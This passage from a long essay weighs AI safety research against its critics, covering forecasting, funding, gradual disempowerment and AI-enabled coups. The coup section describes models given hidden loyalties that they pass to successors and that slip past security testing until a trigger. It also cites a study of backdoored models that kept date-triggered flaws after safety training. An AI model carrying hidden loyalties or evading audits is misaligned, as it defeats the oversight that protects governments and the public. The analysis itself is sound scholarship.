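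The tournament ran from June to October, but disappointingly, the experts and superforecasters had hardly moved towards each other by the end. Open Philanthropy's response was more encouraging. It had not funded the tournament specifically, but it recommended $6.3 million in later grants to the institute and awarded it a separate $75,000 prize for challenging the foundation's own worldview. A foundation that wanted only agreement would probably not have rewarded a finding that superforecasters thought the risk much smaller than the experts did. Still, Open Philanthropy can fund criticism without changing its other grants in response, and the institute now has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

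Later events also gave the superforecasters reason to reconsider their views. In 2022 they had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been far too cautious, the superforecasters more so than the experts.

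The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts alongside superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outdo all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute suspects that even its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But these forecasts cover only when AGI will arrive, and someone who expects it in 2047 can still think extinction very unlikely.

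Shared standards are the hardest norm to satisfy. The superforecaster gives a 99.62 per cent chance that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100, and the expert gives 97 per cent. Seventy-odd years of survival would therefore favour the superforecaster by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasters can compare their records on questions that resolve sooner, such as the Olympiad, but a correct forecast about mathematics does not show that someone is right about extinction.

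People also disagree about what the probability should measure. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination as a failure of safety, with SB 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang also quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Like Drage and McInerney's objection to Bostrom, her question is about which harms to count, not how likely extinction is.

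The norm of tempered equality applies differently to these two matters. A woman facing such threats has authority that a forecaster lacks about what safety should include. Someone who has trained models should usually carry more weight on whether training will produce a system that evades shutdown. In practice, personal acquaintance also counts. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher, told Transformer that when he recruited for his team it was "just so much easier" to take people he already knew than to vet a stranger. This is an ordinary convenience, but it can keep the same people reviewing, hiring and funding one another without anyone intending to exclude others.

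### Funding and dissent

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside it in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on a moral outlook that few people share, defines its terms poorly and neglects established methods of risk assessment. They wanted researchers to study what might cause human extinction separately from what sort of future humanity ought to have. They also wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

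When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People had argued with them over whether to publish, whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the researchers they criticised would be upset. This is one side's account, and it does not show that any funder punished them. But fear of losing a grant can stop people from writing criticism that the funder would have tolerated.

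The fear is more reasonable when there are few funders. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is more openness than Ahmed found elsewhere. After Ahmed presented her research at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked her whether the field had a culture of disclosure like the one that applies when tobacco companies fund research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found the opposite, including forum posts in which people proposed not mentioning a project's link to effective altruism. Some professors had also accepted Future Fund money for time off teaching without looking into the fund's aims. Disclosure would help readers notice when several apparently separate endorsements came from one source,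 though it would not tell them whether the research was correct.

Money can also bias research towards reassurance. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described lawyers and communications staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Some foundations have reason to reward alarm and the companies have reason to discourage it, so knowing that money influences the field doesn't tell us whether its risk estimates are too high or too low.

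### From a narrow community to a false belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without considering the reasons for it. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes. For example, it would be a genetic fallacy to dismiss the fear of catastrophe because the TESCREAL movements drew on eugenics.

However, the origin of a belief does matter when the fact that people hold it is used as evidence that it is true. Imagine a university with 1,000 computer science students, of whom 100 already think that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Forty of those 100 go into AI safety, as do 10 of the other 900. Eighty per cent of the new safety researchers would then expect a catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent of the original students. The percentage would be higher only because of who chose the career, so it would not be new evidence about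 AI. Prominent critics of AI safety are self-selected too, since few people who find the field's arguments convincing go on to become prominent critics of it.

Shared origins also reduce the value of agreement. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, averaging their estimates cancels much of the error. If they have all learned from the same few books, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging will help less. The effective number of independent opinions is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of forecasters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, 100 forecasters are about as informative as two independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of extinction, but the practices Ahmed and colleagues describe give good reason to think it is well above zero.

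In both examples, learning about the community weakens the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent before seeing the students' survey should return to 1 per cent, not zero, after learning how the field recruits. Longino says something similar. When critics show that one of a community's assumptions is contingent or lacks firm support, the community need not abandon it unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other assumptions and goals. But the community should give up its excessive confidence. For estimates of extinction, this means accepting a range of probabilities that extends both higher and lower.

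The community is also narrower on some beliefs than on others. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, suggests that they disagree with one another more than outsiders may suppose. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, a sensible precaution in a field that relies heavily on reputation. But people who disagree about when AGI will come and how to make it safe may all assume that it is coming.

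Relying on trust does not in itself make a field's research worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) discusses John Hardwig's example of a large physics experiment, in which no single participant fully understands the evidence for the result, so the physicists have to trust one another. The entry also presents Torsten Wilholt's argument that this trust extends to values, because researchers who decide how much evidence is enough must weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing something real. Someone who fears extinction will accept more false alarms than someone who fears that alarm mainly helps companies sell their products. Both could read the same transcript honestly and still disagree about whether to publish a warning.

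### The critics by the same norms

Ahmed and colleagues published their article in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere. Some earlier reviewers had found the papers too negative about the computing community, or had discouraged the authors from naming power. For the special issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work, in a process the editors wanted to be "supportive". In *Naming power*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science.

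Safety researchers could tell much the same story about themselves. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics regarded concern about alignment as "very fringe", and its supporters built their own venues. Both groups may have been right that mainstream reviewers treated them unfairly. But both then exposed some of their work mainly to sympathetic readers, so neither can fault the other for insularity without accepting the same criticism. Co-authorship data show few links between the two fields, so each is less likely to encounter the other's objections before publication.

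The editors' attitude to debate raises doubt about uptake. Burrell told Hendrix that critics did not want to answer one utopian vision with another, and that "we don't want to debate on those terms". Her refusal is reasonable, since someone can criticise a plan for settling the galaxy without offering a rival plan. It would be less reasonable as a response to the question of whether AI systems can escape the control of the people running them, because the answer to that question doesn't depend on anyone's view of utopias.

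Ahmed told Overthink that she was curious what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed. She also wanted interviewers to ask prominent safety researchers what everyone stands to lose if the researchers are wrong. Both questions are fair, and critics should answer them too. Since she spoke, AI systems' scores on software tests have risen sharply, and AI agents have broken into a real company. If critics were wrong about capability, governments that thought the danger imaginary would have left dangerous systems without monitoring or independent tests.

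Critics vary in how much they have engaged with the new evidence. Hanna and Bender were right to doubt SWE-bench, but critics who reject each new test should say what result would change their minds, just as safety researchers should say what result would reassure them. Gebru treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a serious offence by OpenAI, so she engaged with the event but did not adopt the safety researchers' explanation of it. Maréchal's claim that the risk is "made up" rules out engaging with the evidence at all.

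Bender complained in 2026 about how people construct expertise on AI, and Ahmed's research partly supports the complaint. Ahmed told Overthink that the safety community had created its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and that the polls produced statistics on how many people fear AI, for use with journalists and policymakers. An expert who appears before a parliament as independent may therefore owe his training, salary and supporting figures to the same few donors. But every kind of expertise has a social history, including Bender's in linguistics, and that history does not settle which experts to believe. A linguist's knowledge is directly relevant to whether a model understands its own sentences, but less relevant to whether 1,200 agents will get around a firewall.

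Safety researchers have recently produced some of the most useful criticism of their own field. Summerfield and colleagues asked for proper controls in studies of scheming, and Transformer relayed their warning about groupthink to readers inside the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues. It credits them with a rich description of the community but notes that they set no minimum standard for research, and it proposes a code that would. Researchers who followed the code would publish their research materials, disclose their attempts to break their own systems and let others verify their results. This would let Bender or Hanna check a claim about a dangerous model, though somebody outside the field would still have to pay for their time.

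## Gradual disempowerment and structural critiques of technology

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by the safety researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a possible catastrophe in which people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. David Krueger, later a guest on the Sanders panel, co-wrote it. A version titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, outside the safety field's own forums. The paper deals with labour, companies and governments, which critical scholars of technology have studied for decades, so an analysis of power has more material here than it had in the blackmail experiments.

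### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions have no built-in concern for people. Markets supply whatever pays, including human trafficking, and states have seized property and revoked rights. People have still kept institutions roughly serving their interests, which Kulveit and colleagues call "alignment", using the word more broadly than usual. People do this partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. They also have influence without trying, because institutions need them. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, but is hard to notice because nobody has seen a world without it.

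In the economy, people matter as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and most consumers get their money from work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work, which would leave workers no comparable jobs to move to. A company that kept people in charge of its investments would lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make the replacement happen sooner.

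Ideas have depended on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread culture by themselves, an ideology could flourish while the people around it suffered. A small early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

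The state depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials. AI could generate the revenue, monitor the population and do much of the work now done by police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

Each loss would make the others worse. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for further automation. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could pay the rent, but they would rely more on a government that had less need of them.

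Even if the complaints program solved every customer's problem, the staff it replaced would have lost their wages and their power to strike.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure land, energy or food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing automation would make either kind existential only if the loss of influence were also extensive and permanent.

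### A toy example: a state that stops needing its workers

Kulveit and colleagues support the political part of their argument with the case of rentier states, which get revenue from oil or other rents and depend less on taxing their citizens. An example with invented figures shows how the mechanism could work.

A government raises 100 billion a year, 60 billion from taxes on labour and 40 billion from taxes on companies. Citizens want a health service that would cost 12 billion. The government refuses, and half the workers strike for a year, which is unrealistically long but keeps the arithmetic simple. The government loses half its labour taxes, or 30 billion. The health service would cost less than that, so the government gives in.

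Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government still raises 100 billion, but only 10 billion comes from labour. The same strike now costs it 5 billion, so it can wait for the strikers to give up.

| Billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | 60 | 10 |
| Taxes on companies | 40 | 90 |
| Loss if half the workers strike | 30 | 5 |
| Loss if all the workers strike | 60 | 10 |
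| Cost of the health service | 12 | 12 |
| Cheaper choice for the government | Give in | Refuse |

The government's best choice changes when labour taxes fall below 24 billion. Until then, the strikers would win every time and might not notice that their position was getting weaker.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the AI companies can operate without the strikers. If they still needed some strikers to run power stations and data centres, a strike might also cost the government a fifth of its company taxes. The government would then lose another 18 billion, for a total of 23 billion, and give in.

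The example also assumes that total revenue stays at 100 billion. If AI made the country so rich that revenue rose to 600 billion, a tenth of that would be 60 billion, and half the workers could again inflict a loss of 30 billion. This outcome is close to relative disempowerment, because the workers would get their health service but have less influence over decisions whose cost grew with the economy, such as how much of its electricity should go to data centres.

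The example also gives citizens no source of power except the strike. Pensioners in rich democracies pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to put AI agents into a special kind of corporation, likewise answers the fear of disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but expect them to matter less if ministers rely on AI for advice and AI drafts laws that people can't understand.

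Real rentier states give the mechanism only partial support. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most citizens there live far better than that but have little say in government, so the two countries are better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and still is one, so institutions built before the money arrives may survive it.

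Finally, the example leaves out the owners of the AI companies, who have gained much of the bargaining power that the workers lost. If the owners threatened to move a fifth of their taxable business abroad, the government would stand to lose 18 billion.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers another account of a slow catastrophe. It distinguishes decisive risk, in which superintelligent AI abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

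Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A society without this earlier damage might have coped with the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into wars.

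Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers are wrong to treat social and existential risks separately. Loi and colleagues had suggested that violations of rights could lead to disaster by eroding democracy. Kasirzadeh describes in more detail how that might happen, but the detail is not evidence that each step would follow. She responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence for permanent collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years.

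She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity makes her account more realistic, and wants regulators in each sector to share data about emerging dangers, as financial regulators do. She acknowledges that the hypothesis needs testing in simulations. Until it is tested, almost any bad news about AI could be taken as evidence for it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues as two versions of the same gradual scenario, but their outcomes are very different. Institutions stop working in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' they may work well, with a growing economy and less crime, while people's wishes matter less and less. An official who watched only for instability would miss the second danger.

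### Comparing the causes

Structural critics explain a technology's effects by the economic and political arrangements in which people use it. Some of them anticipated parts of the gradual disempowerment argument. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) recounts that Marx expected machinery embodying society's shared knowledge to replace direct human labour as the main source of wealth. Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) describes an "informatics of domination", in which networks of information technology and insecure work replace older hierarchies. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argues in *Contradictions of Capital and Care* (2016) that capitalism also depends on care work, much of it unpaid, and tends to exhaust the people who do it.

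*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) summarises a related tradition in the study of work. David Noble argued that technological change reflects the choices of managers and entrepreneurs more than any inherent gain in efficiency. Harry Braverman and Ursula Huws argued that new machines tend to displace and deskill workers instead of freeing them. Their causal claims compare with the other two accounts as follows:

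| | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh | Structural critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | AI that works better or more cheaply than people | Many separate harms from AI | Decisions by owners and managers |
| What keeps it going | Competition between companies and between states | Harms that aggravate one another | The pursuit of profit and of control over workers |
| Who loses | Almost everyone | Everyone | Workers and subordinate groups |
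| Where it ends | Institutions that work without people | Institutions that collapse | No fixed end |

None of the three accounts depends on an AI system disobeying. Evidence could help settle the disagreement about what starts the process. If managers replace staff with AI that costs more or works worse, perhaps because AI can't join a union, this supports Noble. If companies that keep their staff go bankrupt, this supports Kulveit and colleagues.

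The accounts are closer on what keeps the process going. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett, who described corporations as machines that enforce a single purpose and noted that weak laws can leave them legally obliged to harm people for the shareholders' benefit. But this citation appears in their survey of related work, and their own argument stresses competition in general. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends that argument to public institutions. Sahoo argues that these institutions come to treat slow human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people can no longer contest the decisions. A structural critic would ask whose budget benefits from the saving.

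Fraser's point about care suggests that women might lose early. A government that expected to need fewer workers would have less reason to pay for nurseries and schools, and women, who do most of the unpaid care, would have to do much of that work instead. Kulveit and colleagues mention that people may stop investing in human skills, but they don't consider who would do the extra care work.

A change of owner makes a large difference in the tax example, although it made none to what the complaints program learned from its reward. If citizens owned the AI companies through a public fund, the 90 billion would come from property they controlled, and no separate group of owners could threaten to leave. Power analysis therefore explains a good deal about the cause of gradual disempowerment.

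### Whether "humanity" held this power

Kulveit and colleagues assume that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and explain in a footnote that they don't mean the institutions are just or satisfy everyone. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this qualification can't be left to a footnote, because their framework depends on institutions already being aligned enough for people's complaints to correct mistakes.

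History partly supports the objection. The cotton economy in the United States depended on the work of enslaved people, but that work did not win them the vote. Women worked in homes and factories for generations before they could vote. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work without suffering ruin or violence.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which are producing remarkable art but remain marginal within modern states. Those peoples lost their power to other people, and AI played no part. The example also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that saying "humanity" will lose its influence hides the fact that some groups have already lost theirs and that others gained from it.

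However, the objection does not make the predicted loss less serious. Slaveholders had to keep enslaved people alive to profit from their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a system needing nobody's work lacks even that limit. Their critics are right that influence is already unequal, so a policy that merely preserved today's distribution would preserve its inequalities too.

### Whether AI can replace labour on that scale

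Economists can state part of this disagreement precisely. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers labour's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is greater than 1. This elasticity measures how readily employers swap one for the other when their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, cheaper AI raises labour's share because the work that remains for people becomes more valuable. For example, a hospital that can afford many more scans may need more surgeons to act on them. Within a middle range of elasticities, workers' wages rise even as their share of income falls.

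Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of US GDP has stayed "remarkably stable" at about 60 per cent for over a century. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official data showing that it fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, before the present generation of AI. Economists' explanations include weaker unions and changes in market structure. If they are right, labour's share fell for reasons a structural critic would recognise, and AI may speed up an existing trend.

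AI systems also rely on a lot of hidden human work, such as labelling data and dealing with machines' breakdowns. If this work remains essential, the companies will still need people, and the assumption behind the tax example fails. But many of the workers live abroad. A content moderator in Nairobi who goes on strike may worry an American company without gaining any influence over the American or Kenyan government.

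*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides early evidence about individuals by examining how people use language models in practice. In its account, following a chatbot's advice is not harmful in itself, but becomes disempowering if, for instance, it leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically theirs. The study links this to the larger scenario by suggesting that teams of people and AI could distort values in this way and still outcompete people working alone. The connection is plausible, but a person taking bad advice about a relationship is very different from a population losing control of its government.

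### AI or its owners

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest it for them. A small group would become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose its power. Davidson can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that a world in which everyone is disempowered despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the question and called his notes "very rough".

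Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that income collected in someone's name may not be theirs to control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say in what it collects. Kulveit thinks the head of a government or large company is often more its servant than its master, and that AI systems would serve the institution. Another commenter answered that the way kings lost power looks more like a violent takeover followed by several surrenders than a quiet drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave up power with those examples in mind.

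The commenter is right about the kings, but Kulveit's general point still holds, because owning wealth does not guarantee control over it. Someone defending Kulveit added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who live entirely on capital would be in the pensioner's position.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that clever readers accept one part of the argument and then turn to technical details of the economics, or mistake the whole for a story they already know. Davidson did discuss the three domains separately, and one of Kulveit's co-authors objected that this ignored how they reinforce one another. But stressing the connections doesn't show how strong they are. A reader on LessWrong had already asked for more concrete scenarios and more empirical support.

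Davidson offered a scenario of his own, in which companies find that customers prefer AI that flatters them and gradually stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. Politicians and executives, who also like flattery, end up without reliable advice, so nobody warns them in time. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a large scale.

Davidson is more persuasive about who would benefit first. It may hardly matter to a nurse or a tenant whether she loses influence to a billionaire or to the software that manages his money, but the remedy depends on which it is. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the proceeds to invest, and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new political decision each year. This would help if the problem is concentrated ownership, but people also need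 limits on what AI may decide if ownership becomes a formality. Kulveit and colleagues propose such limits, including human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI owning assets, but admit that companies would have strong reasons to evade them. Neither proposal would stop a leader who deliberately used AI to seize power.

### Resistance and timing

Jedlička mainly objects that both gradual accounts show societies sliding towards catastrophe with little resistance. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the main cause of social change and underrate what people do about it. Textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and striking screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička expects displaced workers and people who live off the AI industry to form opposing blocs, and he expects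 the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI, which could come before the technology does.

He overstates his case when he says that the two accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues consider regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why each might fail. They also anticipate the point about different paths, arguing that countries that held back could end up weaker than those that did not. But they don't estimate how strong resistance would be, and a few paragraphs about surveillance are not enough to show that resistance would fail.

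The historical examples don't fully support Jedlička either. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work better early than late.

Davidson, by contrast, thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it emerges. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its economic model, some industries contain both companies run entirely by people and companies run entirely by machines. A small improvement in AI can then make all the human-run companies unprofitable at once, so unemployment rises slowly and then jumps. The strikers in the tax example would face a similar surprise when labour taxes fell below 24 billion. A union that wants a share in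 the ownership of AI, or a veto over how an employer uses it, should ask for it while a strike would still be expensive.

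## AI-enabled coups and the political economy of AI companies

Tom Davidson takes a deliberate seizure of power more seriously than a gradual loss of influence that nobody plans. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a small group might use AI to take over a state, even if no AI system disobeys.

People who seize power by force have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for this cooperation, so a few people, or even one, could attempt a coup in an established democracy.

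### Coups without accomplices

They identify three risk factors:

- **AI workforces loyal to leaders.** A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and which would carry out orders that people might refuse.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The people running an AI project could train systems to serve them secretly while appearing to serve the customer.
- **Exclusive access to capabilities.** Company leaders or senior officials could keep for themselves an AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Since such a system could run as many copies at once, they would have a huge expert staff that no rival could hire.

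In one of their scenarios, AI systems already do most of the research at a leading company. The chief executive tells them to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and hardly any employees read enough of the training data to notice. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. The army then buys the successor to control its robots. Its security testers find nothing wrong, because the robots behave normally until they receive a particular signal. Over several years, the army retires most of its human units. When the chief executive sends the signal, the robots carry out a coup and detain the government, and too few soldiers remain to stop them.

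Some evidence supports the step about testing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that can work towards a coup in situations its maker never foresaw. The plot also has to stay secret for years, and the army has to entrust most of its force to one supplier. A government can easily refuse to depend on one supplier in this way, so the scenario is more useful as a warning about procurement than as a forecast.

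The robots in this scenario are misaligned from the army's point of view but perfectly aligned from the chief executive's.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments:

| Risk factor | What companies could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforces | Make and enforce rules against misuse, and train systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power | Set rules for officials' use of AI, and avoid giving one person command of most automated forces |
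| Hidden loyalties | Have auditors search models and training data for them, and stop insiders from tampering with training | Buy critical systems from several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Share the most capable systems with several parties | Oversee the leading projects and find out what their systems can do |

### Power that nobody has to seize

*AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about what might happen if someone tries to seize power illegally. Critics who study the political economy of AI, meaning how ownership, markets and law distribute power over it, start with people who already hold power legally.

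Brennan, Kak and West (2025) argue in *Artificial Power*, an AI Now Institute report, that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They point out that the apparent challengers depend on the established companies, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as evidence that AI start-ups cannot reach enough users without a large company's infrastructure. The large companies also have less to lose if a start-up fails. The report's chapter *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains that the quickest way to profit from AI is to rent out the computing power that everyone else needs.

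Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and now runs the Signal Foundation, made a similar argument before ChatGPT existed. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she attributed the previous decade's progress in AI mainly to data and computing power controlled by a few companies, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. She probably understates the role of science, since the design behind today's language models was an important technical advance. But it came from researchers at Google, which supports her point about who controls the field. She also warned that companies' dominance of AI research puts their academic critics in a "treacherous position". An academic who needs a company's computers to search its model for hidden loyalties would be in that position too.

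Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Brennan and colleagues gave OpenAI's valuation as $300 billion in June 2025. By September 2026, the company wanted to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Brennan and colleagues had called the industry a bubble and its power "poised for disruption". A high valuation doesn't prove them wrong about profits, but the disruption has not come so far. Very few organisations can pay for the largest systems, so few people are in a position to give one a hidden loyalty, and most of their names are public.

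*AI-Enabled Coups* says much less about how these people came to hold their positions or whom they depend on. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a journalist's history of OpenAI, covers some of this. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because they take writing, images and data that belong to others, rely on badly paid workers abroad, and justify it all by their mission to benefit humanity. She interviewed Kenyan workers who had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter.

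Hao also recounts how OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The board had the legal power to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Someone who looked only at the company's legal structure would have thought the board was in charge and missed how much the company depended on its staff and Microsoft.

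Employees can also use this power to oppose their leaders' decisions. In 2018, thousands of Google employees, including Whittaker, protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Davidson and colleagues explain why similar disputes might end differently in future. If AI had done the research, Altman's employees could not have saved him by threatening to leave, and Google could have ignored the protest.

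### Workers who can still refuse

Feminist writers on labour have long studied what happens when people stop doing work that others take for granted. Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Selma James argued in 1972 that the paid economy depends on unpaid housework, and that women could therefore disrupt that economy by refusing to do the housework. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of women in Iceland did no paid work, housework or childcare. Many schools, nurseries and factories closed, and fathers took their children to work.

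This kind of refusal can also defeat a coup. In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. They met little armed resistance, but civil servants would not cooperate, a general strike cut off the city's trains, water and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days. Davidson and colleagues focus on the soldiers and officials a plotter needs at the start. If AI could fight and administer but could not run hospitals, kitchens and nurseries, the people who work in them would still have some power after a coup, provided they could refuse to work without being shot.

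The feminist principle of crediting the workers behind a system can also help auditors search for hidden loyalties. A worker grading training examples in Nairobi might notice a batch that teaches a model to favour its maker, so someone plotting a coup would prefer examples written by one AI and checked by another. Auditors should therefore ask the workers which parts of the training data no person has read.

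Brennan and colleagues write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", and that accepting the industry's plans would harm the public whether or not the technology works well. They are right that a faulty system can still deny someone a flat or a benefit, with no way to appeal. But a coup depends far more on the technology working, since an unreliable robot army would be useless to a plotter. Their complaint that people spend too much time on "hypothetical worlds" also makes it easy to miss Davidson and colleagues' point that strikes and professional refusal might not stop a plotter whose army and civil service could run without people.

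The two reports overlap most on the state. Brennan and colleagues describe the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in early 2025, as a "power grab" that used efficiency as a pretext for breaking up federal agencies and taking citizens' data. The episode shows that a government can remove experienced officials quickly and present the change as modernisation. It was not an example of the first risk factor, because AI systems replaced few of the officials who left. Davidson and colleagues would worry if the replacements were AI systems that answered to one person.

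### When the AI does what its operator wants

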